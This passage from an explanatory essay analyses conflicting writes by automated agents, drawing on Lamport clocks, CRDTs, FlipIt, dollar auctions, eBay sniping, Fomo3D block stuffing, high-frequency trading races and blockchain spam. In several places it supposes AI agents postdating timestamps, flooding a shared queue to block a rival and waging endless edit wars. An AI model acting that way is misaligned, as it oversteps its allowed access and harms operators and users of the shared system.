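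These were stress tests of old software, with about ten attempts a second on a single field, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Amazon's figures for its Dynamo database are a better one. Over 24 hours, 99.94% of requests from its shopping-cart service found only one version of the cart, according to All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). When conflicting versions became more common, it was usually because of more simultaneous writes by "busy robots (automated client programs)" and rarely by people. The engineers didn't elaborate, citing the sensitivity of the story.

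### Ordering events without clocks

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed that some events can be ordered without trusting any clock. One event happened before another if the same process did them in that order, or if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt. If *a* happened before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* also happened before *c*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means neither could have influenced the other.

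If the agent that writes B has first read A, the write of A happened before the write of B, whatever the clocks show. If both agents write before hearing from each other, the writes are concurrent. An outside observer with a perfect stopwatch might still be able to tell which came first, but the order can't be established from inside the system.

Lamport's logical clock is a counter that preserves this order. Each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past that number. This would fix the two-second error, because the B-agent's machine would receive A's number when it read A and would give its own write a higher one.

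The counters can't show whether two writes were concurrent, because concurrent events can get different numbers too. Lamport broke ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes, which put every event in a single sequence. In a footnote, he noted that this favors some processes over others and suggested varying the ranking if a fairer method is desired. Either way, the order of two concurrent writes is a convention the designers chose.

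### Version vectors

A version vector preserves information that a single counter loses, by keeping one counter for each machine that has handled a write to the item. Dynamo uses version vectors under the name "vector clocks". One version supersedes another if all of its counters are at least as high as the other's and at least one is higher. If each version has a counter that is higher than the other's, the writes were concurrent.

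Suppose machine X handled the original value of the field, which therefore has the vector (X:1). The A-agent and the B-agent both read it.

1. The A-agent writes A through machine Y, giving (X:1, Y:1).
2. The B-agent writes B through machine Z, giving (X:1, Z:1).
3. Neither vector covers the other, so the database keeps both values and returns both to the next reader.
4. The reader chooses a value and writes it through X, giving (X:2, Y:1, Z:1), which supersedes both.

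Last-writer-wins would have silently discarded one of the values at step 3. To detect the conflict, a writer usually has to read the current vector before writing. According to Kingsbury, Cassandra's developers rejected version vectors early on because a pure timestamp rule cut the round trips for a write from two to one.

Step 4 is the problem in the A-or-B case, because somebody still has to choose. If the A-agent reads next, it will choose A. The B-agent will then read A and write B, with a vector that covers all earlier writes. After that, the database has no concurrent writes to detect. Each agent has seen the other's value and replaces it deliberately, so the database treats every revert as a proper successor to the version it undoes.

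Dynamo leaves the choice to the application when it can. The shopping cart program merges the conflicting versions, so an item a customer added never disappears, but an item the customer deleted can come back. For data such as customers' session information, Amazon uses Dynamo's last-writer-wins rule.

### Data types that merge themselves

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, builds the merging into the data. Its merge function has to satisfy three conditions, which together guarantee that copies agree no matter how their messages were ordered or repeated:

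- Merging *x* with *y* gives the same result as merging *y* with *x*.
- When merging three versions, it makes no difference which two are merged first.
- Merging a version with itself changes nothing.

Combining two sets meets all three conditions. If the list of services were a set that agents could only add to, merging "db, mail" with "db, web" would give "db, mail, web" and prevent the lost update. This works because the two writes commute, meaning they have the same result in either order. Kingsbury's Cassandra tests lost 28% of the confirmed changes to a single field, but all 2,000 elements that clients added to a set survived.

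Setting a field to A and setting it to B don't commute, because the final value depends on the order. A designer can still build a CRDT for the field, but only by adding a rule for handling conflicting values. One such rule is last-writer-wins, which keeps the value with the highest timestamp and meets all three conditions. Kingsbury described it as a CRDT, though a poor one because it destroys information. The merge could instead keep the larger value, so B would always win. It could also keep both values, but the server would then have two timeouts when it needs one.

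Averaging breaks the second condition because the result depends on which values are averaged first. With timeouts of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 67.5 seconds, but starting with the last two gives 52.5. Even a compromise that met the conditions would leave both agents with a value they have instructions to change.

CRDTs guarantee that copies converge. Helland, in *Don't Get Stuck in the CON Game (V3)*, quotes a definition from a 2011 paper by Marc Shapiro and others: "Correct replicas that have delivered the same updates have equivalent state." Ten copies have converged if they all hold B, or if they all hold both A and B, but in neither case has anyone settled what the timeout should be.

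In an experiment with language-model agents, saving every contribution did not make the agents agree. *S-Bus* describes a system that, like a CRDT, prevents lost updates, but it does so by refusing a write if the agent's information is out of date. When several agents wrote to one shared text, this system kept everyone's contributions, and the result contradicted itself in 100% of trials. Under last-writer-wins, the text contradicted itself in 85.6% of trials, because overwriting had removed some of the contradictions. A language model did the grading, so the exact gap is uncertain, but both rates are high.

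### Writers that exploit the order

These methods assume that writers don't manipulate the order to get their way. Amazon's engineers wrote that Dynamo's environment was "assumed to be non-hostile", which was reasonable for a database used only by the company's own services. Lamport's algorithms also depend on every process following the rules. An agent with a strong reason to keep a field at A might not follow them, and under last-writer-wins it has two easy ways to gain an advantage.

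The A-agent can postdate its writes. Apache Cassandra's *Query timestamps* explains that a client can choose the timestamp that orders its own change. If the A-agent dates its write ten years ahead, every copy will discard the B-agent's correctly dated writes for the next ten years. The B-agent's best response is to date its own write eleven years ahead, and the A-agent's best response to that is to date its next write twelve years ahead. This could continue until both agents reach the largest timestamp the database can store, where the tie rule would set the field to B.

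Far-future timestamps already cause trouble by accident. In Cassandra, a deletion with such a timestamp leaves a tombstone, which users call a "doomstone", that suppresses later writes. Kingsbury warned that one faulty client could destroy every write to a record for days or weeks. The developers have since added a setting that rejects timestamps outside a chosen range, but it has no limits by default, so that older programs keep working. Cassandra does refuse client-chosen timestamps for conditional updates, which change a field only if it currently holds a specified value.

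Logical clocks make postdating less useful. An agent could add a million to its counter, but a rival that read the new value would have to move its own counter past that number before writing. The agent would beat only rivals that hadn't yet read the inflated counter.

The other way to gain is to write again, which requires no false timestamp and works even if the clocks are perfect. The A-agent reads B and writes A. This write is later in real time, has a higher logical clock value and supersedes B under a version vector, so every copy keeps A until the B-agent writes again.

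## When the last change stands: the incentive to persist and overwrite

How long A stays in the field depends on how soon the B-agent writes again. Suppose both agents can see the field at all times, and each answers the other's write after a fixed reaction delay. When agent *i* writes, its value stands until agent *j* answers, which takes *d*ⱼ minutes. Agent *j*'s value then stands for *d*ᵢ minutes. Agent *i* therefore holds the field for this share of the time:

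*d*ⱼ / (*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ)

If the A-agent responds to each overwrite after one minute and the B-agent after four, A stands for four minutes out of every five, or 80% of the time. This share depends only on the response times, so it is the same whether A is a sensible timeout or a terrible one.

This is only an illustration because real delays vary, but it reproduces A's one-third share when both agents check the file once a minute, with delays of 40 seconds for the A-agent and 20 seconds for the B-agent. It also fits the case of Mathbot, which ran daily, and FrescoBot, which ran every month or two. Mathbot would have responded after half a day on average, so FrescoBot's links stood for about half a day in every 30 to 60 days, or 0.8% to 1.7% of the time.

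Under this rule, an agent gains by responding faster. If the A-agent cuts its delay from one minute to 30 seconds, its share rises from 80% to 89%. If the B-agent then halves its own delay, the shares go back to 80% and 20%, but the field now changes 48 times an hour instead of 24.

Writes usually cost something, such as computing time or a fee for each call to a model. Let *c* be the cost of a write, measured in minutes of control. In each cycle, agent *i* writes once and holds the field for *d*ⱼ minutes, so its net payoff per minute is:

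(*d*ⱼ − *c*) / (*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ)

If the rival takes longer than *c* to answer, every write is worth making, so agent *i* does best by answering as fast as it can. If the rival answers sooner, every write is a net loss, so agent *i* does best by giving up rather than slowing down.

Suppose a write is worthwhile only if it brings more than two minutes of control, and each agent can overwrite the other within one minute. Neither gains by continuing to fight, but if one gives up, the other keeps control without writing again. There are therefore two equilibria, and in each, one agent stands ready to answer any write while the other gives up. Each agent benefits if its rival expects it never to stop. A bot with fixed rules is convincing because it can't stop, but two such bots will keep overwriting each other at a loss until a person intervenes.

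### Paying to write without looking

Agents can't always see whose change currently stands. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which two players compete for a resource and neither knows who controls it. The game was designed with computer security in mind. For example, an attacker steals a password, and the defender resets it from time to time but can't tell whether the attacker had it between resets. A player can take control at any moment by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty, and finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's payoff is the share of time it controls the resource, minus its total penalty per unit of time.

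The game suits agents that make blind writes, since such an agent wastes any write it makes while its own value is already there.

Suppose each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. Each move reduces player 0's payoff by *k*₀ and player 1's by a larger amount, *k*₁. Player 0 chooses a rate of α₀ moves per hour, and player 1 chooses α₁. The following derivation finds the equilibrium for the case where player 0 moves at least as often as player 1.

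1. Player 0's moves are 1/α₀ hours apart. The probability that player 1 moves in any one of these gaps is α₁/α₀.
2. When player 1 does move, it does so at a random point in the gap, and so holds the resource for half the gap on average. Its overall share of the time is α₁/(2α₀).
3. After subtracting the cost of moves, player 0's payoff is 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − *k*₀α₀, and player 1's is α₁ × (1/(2α₀) − *k*₁).
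4. If α₀ is below 1/(2*k*₁), the bracket in player 1's payoff is positive and player 1 gains by speeding up, even past player 0. Player 0, with its cheaper moves, would then speed up too. If α₀ is above 1/(2*k*₁), player 1 does best by not moving at all, and player 0 could save money by slowing down. The rates can settle only at α₀ = 1/(2*k*₁), where player 1 earns zero at any rate up to player 0's.
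5. Player 0 must also have no reason to change its rate. Moving slightly faster brings it extra control worth α₁/(2α₀²), and this has to equal the extra cost, *k*₀. Putting in α₀ = 1/(2*k*₁) gives α₁ = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²).

At these rates, player 0 loses control for *k*₀/(2*k*₁) of the time and spends the same amount on moves, so its payoff is 1 − *k*₀/*k*₁. Player 1 spends as much as its control is worth, so its payoff is zero. The rates match Theorem 1 of the paper, and the payoffs match those in its proof.

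In this example, one writer's cost per write is twice the other's. Cost is measured in hours of control, so a cost of 0.01 equals the value of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, of control.

| | Cheaper writer | Dearer writer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per write | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Writes per hour | 25 | 12.5 |
| Share of time in control | 75% | 25% |
| Spent on writes | 25% | 25% |
| Net payoff | 50% | 0 |

If both costs fall tenfold, to 0.001 and 0.002, the rates rise to 250 and 125 writes an hour, and every other row below the costs stays the same. Anyone who relies on the field has to deal with ten times as many changes, and the two writers are no better off.

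If only the cheaper writer's cost falls tenfold, that writer still writes 25 times an hour and its payoff rises from 50% to 95%, while its rival drops from 12.5 writes an hour to 1.25. Each side therefore has a reason to lower its own cost per write. When both do, their advantages cancel out and they write far more often than before.

The two players together spend *k*₀/*k*₁ of the resource's value on fighting. When their costs are equal, this fraction is 1, so they spend all of it. Each holds the resource half the time, spends half its value on moves, and would have done just as well by not taking part. The waste is greatest when the players are evenly matched, as two copies of the same software with different instructions roughly are.

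A player can do better by announcing its rate and sticking to it. In the table's example, suppose the cheaper writer commits to slightly more than 25 writes an hour. A rival that knows this stays out, because it would lose money no matter how often it wrote. The committed writer then holds the resource all the time and spends just over a quarter of the resource's value on writes, so its payoff rises from 50% to almost 75% of that value. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to move fast and to make their own moves much cheaper than an attacker's.

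A regular schedule is a bad idea if the rival can see when the last move happened, as it can on any page with a public history. The rival can then move just after each scheduled move and hold the resource almost all the time. In the once-a-minute case, the B-agent could write one second after the A-agent and hold the field for 59 seconds of every minute instead of 40, without any extra writes.

The A-agent could defend itself by choosing its intervals at random, so that the time since its last write gives no clue to when the next will come. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that an informed rival can then do no better than to move at regular intervals or give up. In their simulations, the defender did better when it added a fixed pause before each random wait. When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, the pause raised the defender's payoff from 50% to 72%. An agent that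 learned to win this kind of contest might well adopt a schedule that looks erratic to someone reading its logs.

### Contests that stop when somebody gives up

Game theorists have two older models of contests in which both sides use up resources and the more persistent side wins. These contests resemble edit wars, but the models can mislead if applied too directly.

In a war of attrition, two players wait for a prize at a cost that grows with time, and the first to give up loses the prize. *Serious Games* (2025), a paper on contests between people and AI, notes that biologists also apply the model to insects and territorial animals. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and waiting costs each player 1 a minute. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each gives up at random, at a rate of 0.1 a minute. Another minute costs 1 and brings roughly a one-in-ten chance of winning 10, so neither player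 prefers staying to leaving. The contest lasts five minutes on average, so the players together spend an average of 10, the full value of the prize. This is the same total waste as in FlipIt with equal costs.

In an edit war, each agent gets the state it wants for part of the time, whereas in a war of attrition nobody has the prize until the end, when one player gets all of it. Even a much slower agent therefore gains something from its writes, so two agents that are both behaving sensibly can continue an edit war indefinitely if each write uses few enough resources.

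The incentive to persist is worse in the dollar auction, a party game that the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. The two highest bidders for a dollar bill both pay, but only the highest gets the dollar. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and another has bid a dollar. As Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains, the first player will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The second player then faces the same choice, so the bidding continues past the value of the dollar.

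Careful players should anticipate this. In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved that, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, no equilibrium brings in more, on average, than the prize is worth. But once only two bidders remain, they can escalate until they have used up everything they stood to gain.

Real players do worse than that fairly often. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a version with 1,395 people, each paired with another person or an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. The players raised a shared bid in steps of 5 points, and at the end of a round both paid their own last bid. The median pair had an average closing price of 50. At that price the winner pays 50 and the loser can pay as much as 45, so together they can spend up to 95 points on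 a 100-point prize. In 14.2% of pairs, the average closing price was higher than the prize.

Some pairs of people escaped the conflict by taking turns to win at low prices. Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs, but in only 5.1% of pairs that included an AI agent. Ferraz and Houf attribute the difference to their particular agents, which they trained on 206 human pairs. Only 28 of those pairs had ended with both players ahead, so the agents had very few truces to learn from. That explanation seems fair, and the same problem could affect other agents that learn from records of ordinary conflict.

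Players' beliefs about their opponents also mattered. Regardless of the actual opponent, prices rose by 6.7% of the prize when people read that they were or might be facing a human, and fell by 8.8% when they read that they might be facing an AI trained to play optimally. If this carries over to people who set the intervals for their bots, an owner might fight harder against a rival bot that carries a person's name.

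The trap in a dollar auction comes from rising bids that both sides have to pay. In an edit war, the forty-first revert uses the same resources as the first and gains the same amount of time. An agent that has made 40 reverts has no large stake to lose by stopping, so it is under no more pressure to continue than one that has made none. This should make edit wars easier to end than dollar auctions. But rising bids eventually force someone out of a dollar auction, while two bots whose writes use almost no resources face no similar pressure to quit.

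### Writing just before a deadline

So far, we have assumed that every minute in control is worth the same, but often only one moment counts. If a company copies the configuration file to all its servers at five o'clock and ignores it for the rest of the day, it doesn't matter which agent controlled the field at noon.

An agent now has an incentive to write so late that its rival has no time to respond. The B-agent, which needs four minutes to react, can't respond to any write after 4:56. The A-agent reacts within a minute, but it can't respond to a write at 4:59:30 either. The B-agent can therefore beat its faster rival by scheduling a write for the last few seconds. If both agents do this, the result depends on whose write the system happens to process last.

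Online auctions provide the best evidence that people respond to this incentive. On eBay, a bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the site bids for them, going only as high as needed to beat the other bidders. The highest bid wins, so this isn't last-writer-wins, and eBay used to advise people to enter their true maximum early and forget about it. That advice works badly against people who raise their bids when they are outbid. Suppose a rival enters $60 for an old clock but would go up to $100 if outbid. A bidder who enters $80 on Monday will lose because the rival has time to respond, but the same bid three seconds before the end will win the clock for a little over $60. Bidders call this late bidding sniping.

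Amazon's auctions at the time had nearly the same rules as eBay's, except that eBay's closed at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 auctions from each site, all completed between October 1999 and January 2000.

| Auctions with a bid in the | eBay | Amazon |
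|---|---|---|
| last minute | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |
| last ten seconds | 29 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

(For Amazon, they measured back from when the auction would have ended without the late bids.) A last-minute bid won 66 of the 89 eBay auctions that had one.

The study's most persuasive evidence is that bidders with more past transactions bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon. Procrastination would have produced the same pattern on both sites. eBay bidders also bid later on antiques than on computers, which makes sense if experts don't want to show amateurs which antiques are valuable. When the researchers wrote to 368 last-minute bidders on eBay, only 20% replied, but 91% of those who did said they normally planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down.

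Sniping carries the risk that a bid will arrive too late, which had happened to 86% of respondents at least once. Even esnipe.com, a service that placed late bids automatically, reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. People took this risk because an early bid gave their rivals time to respond.

The two sites differed in other ways, and people chose which to use, so the comparison can't prove that the closing rule caused the difference. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, assigned people to rules at random to avoid this problem. Pairs of bidders competed for imaginary goods that the experimenters would redeem for between $6 and $10. Over 18 auctions, many bidders learned to bid late or to stop doing so, depending on the rule. At first, about 40% placed a late bid under every rule. By the eighteenth auction,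 the figure had dropped to about 10% where a late bid extended the auction. With a fixed close, it had risen to about 50% when late bids had a one-in-five chance of getting lost, and to about 80% when they always arrived.

A language model showed the same pattern in a simulation. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, bid in a simplified version of eBay. The winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed close, but in only 2 of 30 with an extension. The closing rule changed when GPT-4o bid, but the model may have recognised a familiar situation instead of working out the incentive, because its training data very probably included descriptions of sniping.

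Programs respond much faster than people, so a last-moment bid against them has to come much closer to the deadline. *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023) simulates the roughly 12-second auctions in which programs compete to assemble the next batch of transactions on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Bidders that left their rivals no time to react did well, but their advantage shrank if they revealed their bids 50 milliseconds or more before the close. An unpredictable closing time can also hurt these late bidders, because the auction may end before they have bid.

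Extending the deadline removes most of the reward for sniping, but it would be a poor way to settle the dispute over the timeout. An auction with extensions still ends, because the price rises until only one bidder is left. Resetting the field takes the A-agent and the B-agent the same little effort each time, so they can keep doing it, and each write would postpone the deadline again.

### Fomo3D and the blocked rivals

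Fomo3D, a gambling game that ran on Ethereum in 2018, combined an extending deadline with something very close to last-writer-wins. Players bought "keys", and their money went into a pot. A timer counted down from 24 hours, and each purchase added 30 seconds. When the timer reached zero, the most recent buyer won the largest share of the pot. Keys became more expensive as people bought more, which was supposed to end each round eventually. Many players used bots to buy keys, and according to *SoK* (2019), a survey of attacks on Ethereum, many people speculated that the game would never end.

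The first round ended on August 22, 2018, when one player won by stopping everyone else from buying. The prize was 10,469 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth between two and three million dollars.

Ethereum handles transactions in batches called blocks. At the time, each block had room for a fixed amount of computation, and the miners who assembled the blocks gave priority to whoever paid the most for it. *The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* (2018) reconstructs what happened from the public record. The winner bought a key and then sent a stream of transactions to a program that only used up computation. The winner paid well above the usual price, so miners put these transactions first, which left little or no room for anyone else's purchase. Filling a block cost about 4 ether. The winner kept this up for 175 seconds, until the timer ran out.

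One rival nearly made a purchase in time. It offered eleven times the winner's price and got its purchase into a block, but the purchase failed because the rival had allowed too little computation for it. It tried again two blocks later, just after the timer had reached zero. By then, any call to the game would end the round, so the rival's second attempt confirmed the winner's victory and cost the rival 1.7 ether in fees.

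Vice reported at the time that Fomo3D's developers estimated the winner had spent 40 to 50 ether preparing, less than 0.5% of the prize. One developer thought the winner had spent days studying the other players' bots and had "found a moment when no other human players were playing". The bots were easier to beat because they behaved predictably, much like a FlipIt player who moves on a fixed schedule.

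The next two rounds ended with similar attacks, for prizes of 3,264 and 376 ether. Fewer people took part each time, presumably because players now knew how the game would be won.

Most attempts of this kind fail. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), a study of Ethereum's transaction history, identified 50 such attacks, of which 13 succeeded. The attacker has to block every rival purchase until the timer runs out, because a single one that gets through puts someone else in the lead. But in Fomo3D's first round the prize was two hundred times the cost, so even a one-in-four chance of winning it would have been well worth taking.

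An extending deadline works only if the other players can use the extra time. Amazon's bidders had no easy way to stop each other from bidding, but Fomo3D's players competed for space in the same blocks, so one player could crowd out the others. Agents that share a server may be able to do the same. If all writes to the configuration file pass through one queue that handles twenty requests a minute, the A-agent can set the field to A and then fill the queue with harmless requests until the deadline passes.

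## When the first to arrive wins: the incentive to race

Under a first-arrival rule, an agent that loses can keep sending requests, but it can't overwrite the winner, so persistence gains it nothing unless the resource becomes free again. To win, an agent must put in its effort before the contest ends, either by getting faster or by sending more requests in the hope that one arrives at the right moment.

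Sending more requests helps most when nobody knows when the resource will come free, as often happens with a lock on a file. Suppose the A-agent asks for the field every *a* seconds and the B-agent asks more often, every *b* seconds. When the field comes free, the B-agent's next request is at most *b* seconds away. The A-agent's next request falls within those *b* seconds with probability *b*/*a*, and then it is equally likely to come before or after the B-agent's. The A-agent therefore wins with this probability:

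*b* / (2*a*)

If the A-agent sends a request once a minute and the B-agent sends one every ten seconds, the A-agent wins one time in twelve. It can even the odds by sending one every ten seconds too. If both then speed up to 30 requests a second, the odds are still even, but the system has to handle 300 times as many requests.

### Why stock exchanges reward speed

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Firms called market makers post standing offers to buy and sell, and change them in response to news. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when public news raises its value to £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while six other firms send orders to buy at the old price. All seven firms saw the news at the same moment and have equally fast equipment, but the exchange has to process one message first. Six times out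 of seven, that message is an order to buy, and the market maker loses 5p a share. With *N* equally fast firms, including the market maker, the probability of this loss is (*N* − 1)/*N*. Traders call this sniping, though on eBay the word means bidding as late as possible.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the prize to this one-at-a-time processing. All seven firms in this example know the same thing, but one of them still makes a profit because the exchange has to process somebody's message first. A firm that becomes slightly faster than the others will win every such race instead of one in seven, so each firm has a reason to pay for better equipment. Market makers allow for their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for the race.

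Budish and colleagues' main example was two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. When one price jumps, the other is briefly out of date, and a trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. Such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each one hardly changed. They estimated that this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

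Competition usually reduces profits by forcing prices down. Here, the profit depends on the size of the price jump, which faster equipment doesn't reduce. Faster equipment only raises the speed a firm needs to be first, so the race has no natural end.

### What the races cost

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so for years researchers could see only who won a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses records that include failed orders. Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message between the exchange and its traders on 43 days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. The paper counts a race whenever two or more participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

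The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than the first losing one, but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. About 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume took place in races, and six firms won 82% of the races.

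The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that the races worked like a tax of roughly half a basis point, or £5 on every £100,000 of trading. They estimated that a rule eliminating the races would cut by 17% what investors pay to trade immediately. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

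The worldwide total is the least certain of these figures because it extends nine weeks of British data to every other country. Budish had also proposed a remedy for the races years before he helped measure them. But the counts come directly from the exchange's messages, and the paper's claims about harm are restrained. It concludes that ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about the tax, although the tax adds up to a meaningful cost for large investors.

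### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then treats them all as if they had arrived together. Everyone who trades in the batch pays or receives the same price. In the £10.00 example, the market maker's cancellation will almost always arrive before the batch closes, and the exchange will remove the offer. If the cancellation arrives too late, none of the six buyers gains by being first, so they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.05.

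Speed still matters if the batch closes after the faster firm's order arrives but before the slower firm's does. Suppose one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rival and the exchange runs a batch every 100 milliseconds. News can come at any point in the interval, so the probability that the close falls between the two orders is:

0.1 / 100 = 0.001, or 0.1%

When the exchange processes orders one at a time, the same speed advantage lets the faster firm win every race between the two. With batching, a firm that would have paid £1 million for that advantage should pay only about £1,000. The benefit of batching depends heavily on the interval between batches. The faster firm's advantage would matter in 10% of cases with batches every millisecond, and in 0.002% with batches every five seconds.

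Very short batches can also reduce competition. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, modelled fast traders competing for out-of-date offers. In their model, frequent batches make it more likely that only one fast trader arrives in time for a given batch and keeps the profit because no rival bids against it. Longer intervals give more traders time to arrive and compete.

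Making everyone wait also has a drawback. The Taiwan Stock Exchange processed trades in batches for many years, and between 2010 and 2014 it cut the interval between batches in stages from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better overall after the cuts. This is consistent with the case for batches every tenth of a second, because even Taiwan's shortest interval was 50 times as long.

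*Experiments in high-frequency trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) compared batched and continuous trading in a laboratory market where traders could pay for a faster connection. It found that under batching, traders spent less on speed and preyed less on each other, and transaction costs were lower.

Taiwan's stock exchange switched from processing orders in batches to processing them continuously on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with Korean ones. As the theory predicts, market makers lost more to traders who acted on news before the market makers could change their offers. Trading became more expensive in the busiest shares, but not in quieter ones, where the other costs and profits of market making fell enough to offset the higher losses. Share prices did not become clearly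 more or less accurate.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same change. It uses Hong Kong for comparison and reports that continuous trading lowered trading costs and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-speed trading firms, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The pandemic was disrupting every market at the time, so the choice of comparison may also explain part of the disagreement. Indriawan and colleagues chose South Korea partly because its response to the pandemic resembled Taiwan's, and they got similar results for periods further from the start of the outbreak. Their account seems more reliable, but neither study tested batches nearly as short as the ones Budish and colleagues had in mind.

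Both studies found that trading volume rose when Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. Exchanges earn much of their revenue from volume, so an exchange that moved to batches could lose money even if its customers gained. That may be why batch auctions have remained rare. By late 2021, only one American exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to run them, and it planned to offer them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, suggests that researchers may also be missing something about how markets work, and has called for carefully designed market experiments.

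### Flooding a blockchain

In London, trading firms raced by getting faster. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that anyone sent the same order through several of the exchange's entry points to exploit its random delays. They guessed the exchange would have caught anyone who tried. On some blockchains, bots instead send huge numbers of nearly identical requests.

Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are networks that process transactions faster and more cheaply than Ethereum and then record the results there. Each has a single operator that orders transactions. Arbitrum's original rule was first come, first served. Base puts transactions with higher fees first and generally breaks ties by arrival time. Bots usually compete for arbitrage, which means buying a token where its price is lower and selling it where its price is higher. The first bot to do so removes the price difference, leaving no profit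 for the others.

Bots on these networks can't see other people's transactions until the network has processed them, so a bot that waits for published information may be too late. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares this to a bookshop that will soon receive a rare book, which it will sell for $400 and a collector will buy for $500. Alice waits for the shop's website, which updates every ten minutes, while Bob checks the live inventory over and over. Bob may find the book first, but the shop has to answer all his queries. On a blockchain, Bob's method is to send a transaction containing a small program that checks prices, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. Most of these transactions find no profitable trade, but the network still has to run them.

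Random delays on the way to the operator also favour volume over speed. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, explain that a faster connection brings less benefit on these networks than on a stock exchange, so traders send several copies of a transaction and hope that one arrives first. If the order of arrival were random, a bot that sent nine copies against a rival's one would win nine times out of ten. Bots could often pay a higher fee to move up the queue instead, but Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025), in *First-Spammed, First-Served*, found that the senders of failed transactions rarely did so.

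Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) examined one bot on Base in detail. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from influencing the order of transactions.) In one successful arbitrage, the bot made $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. For each success, it made about 350 attempts that found nothing. Together they used about 650 times as much computation as a simple arbitrage needs. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base expanded its capacity considerably, and such bots took up almost all the increase.

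Flashbots has a reason to stress the waste, because it develops auctions that would replace this kind of competition, but other researchers found much the same. Solmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, attributed 51% of the computation on Base in early 2025 to arbitrage bots, compared with 55% on Optimism and about 7% on Arbitrum. Arbitrum had a higher minimum fee than Base at the time, which probably helped keep its share lower.

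*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts to expect at a given fee. In a simple version of the model, one user's transaction creates an opportunity worth *V*, and bots send *n* attempts that cost *c* each. The network runs all *n* + 1 transactions in random order, and the first attempt after the user's transaction wins *V*.

1. Some bot gets the prize unless the user's transaction comes last, which has probability 1/(*n* + 1).
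2. The attempts therefore earn *V* × *n*/(*n* + 1) in total, or *V*/(*n* + 1) each, on average.
3. Bots keep adding attempts as long as each one earns more than it costs. They stop when *V*/(*n* + 1) = *c*, so *n* = *V*/*c* − 1.

If the opportunity is worth 10 cents and the fee for each attempt is 1 cent, the bots send 9 attempts. If the fee falls to a tenth of a cent, they send 99, and at a hundredth of a cent they send 999. In each case they spend nearly all of the 10 cents on fees. Lower fees lead to many more attempts and leave the bots no better off, as lower move costs do for the players in FlipIt.

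The history of Base fits this model fairly well. In March 2024, a change to Ethereum greatly reduced the fees on these networks, and Base then increased its capacity. By June 2025, the computation that spam bots used on Base had grown 184-fold, while all other use had grown about 11-fold. Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it in steps. Spam's share of computation was 27% just before the first step and mostly below 10% from March to June 2026.

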